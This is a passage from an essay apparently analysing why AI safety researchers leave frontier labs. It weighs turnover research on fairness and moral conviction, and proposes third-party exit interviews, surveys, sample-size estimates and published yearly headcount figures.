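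It is doubtful how far these numbers apply to a frontier lab. *A Meta-Analysis of Antecedents and Correlates of Employee Turnover* (Griffeth, Hom and Gaertner, 2000) showed that the links between turnover and its causes vary with circumstances, and the circumstances here are unusual. Pay is already high, so unfair pay might matter less than it did in the hospital, although DeepMind's staff still mentioned the money at rival labs. Safety researchers also have many job offers, so one who thinks a lab's procedures are unfair can leave within weeks, while a nurse who thinks the same of a hospital may have nowhere better to go. Fairness could therefore have more effect on who leaves a lab than on who leaves a hospital.

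Strong moral views probably have the opposite effect, for the reasons Skitka gives. The evidence does not justify a designer promising the board that a fairer procedure will prevent more than a few departures.

### Data that would settle more

Confidential exit interviews would reach the people who leave quietly. A university or other third party should conduct them, because departing staff may not trust the lab with a complaint about its chief executive. The lab would have to agree in advance that talking to the interviewer does not breach confidentiality. It would see only combined results, and only once enough people had left, perhaps ten, to hide each person's answers. The interviewer would ask each person the two questions used above to sort the public departures. Repeating the interview 18 months later would show how many answers had changed.

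But exit interviews alone can't show why people leave. If 60% of leavers call the release procedure unfair, but so do 60% of those who stayed, that opinion doesn't distinguish the two groups. The survey suggested earlier, which would ask safety staff about fairness and moral conviction before each major decision, would allow this comparison. The third party could run it and add a question about job offers, to see whether people who find the procedure unfair leave mainly when they have somewhere to go. *Predictors of turnover amongst volunteers*, a meta-analysis of 117 studies, examined whether people stay for different reasons than they leave, and a study of AI labs should allow for that possibility.

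The survey should also ask how colleagues influenced the decision to leave. *You Really Affect Me* (Gharbi, Aliane et al., 2022) studied fairness, social influence and the wish to leave among 558 bank employees in Tunis. Teams at a lab are small, and Campbell's departure followed Brundage's. One resignation may cause the next, so five people leaving together should not be counted as five independent judgements on the company.

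The main obstacle is the small number of safety staff. Suppose that 10% of the staff who think the procedure is fair leave within a year, compared with 20% of those who think it is unfair. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference, a study would need about 200 people in each group. The total of 400 is slightly more than all the safety staff Glass.ai found at the four labs. With Anthropic's 119, collecting that much data would take more than three years, and the company might well have changed its procedure by then. Pooling several labs' results would work only if they all asked the same questions.

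Labs could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing four numbers each year for their safety staff and for their other technical staff: how many they had in January, how many joined, how many left the company and how many moved to other work inside it. These figures wouldn't reveal trade secrets or require anyone to explain a resignation, and an external auditor could check them against the payroll.
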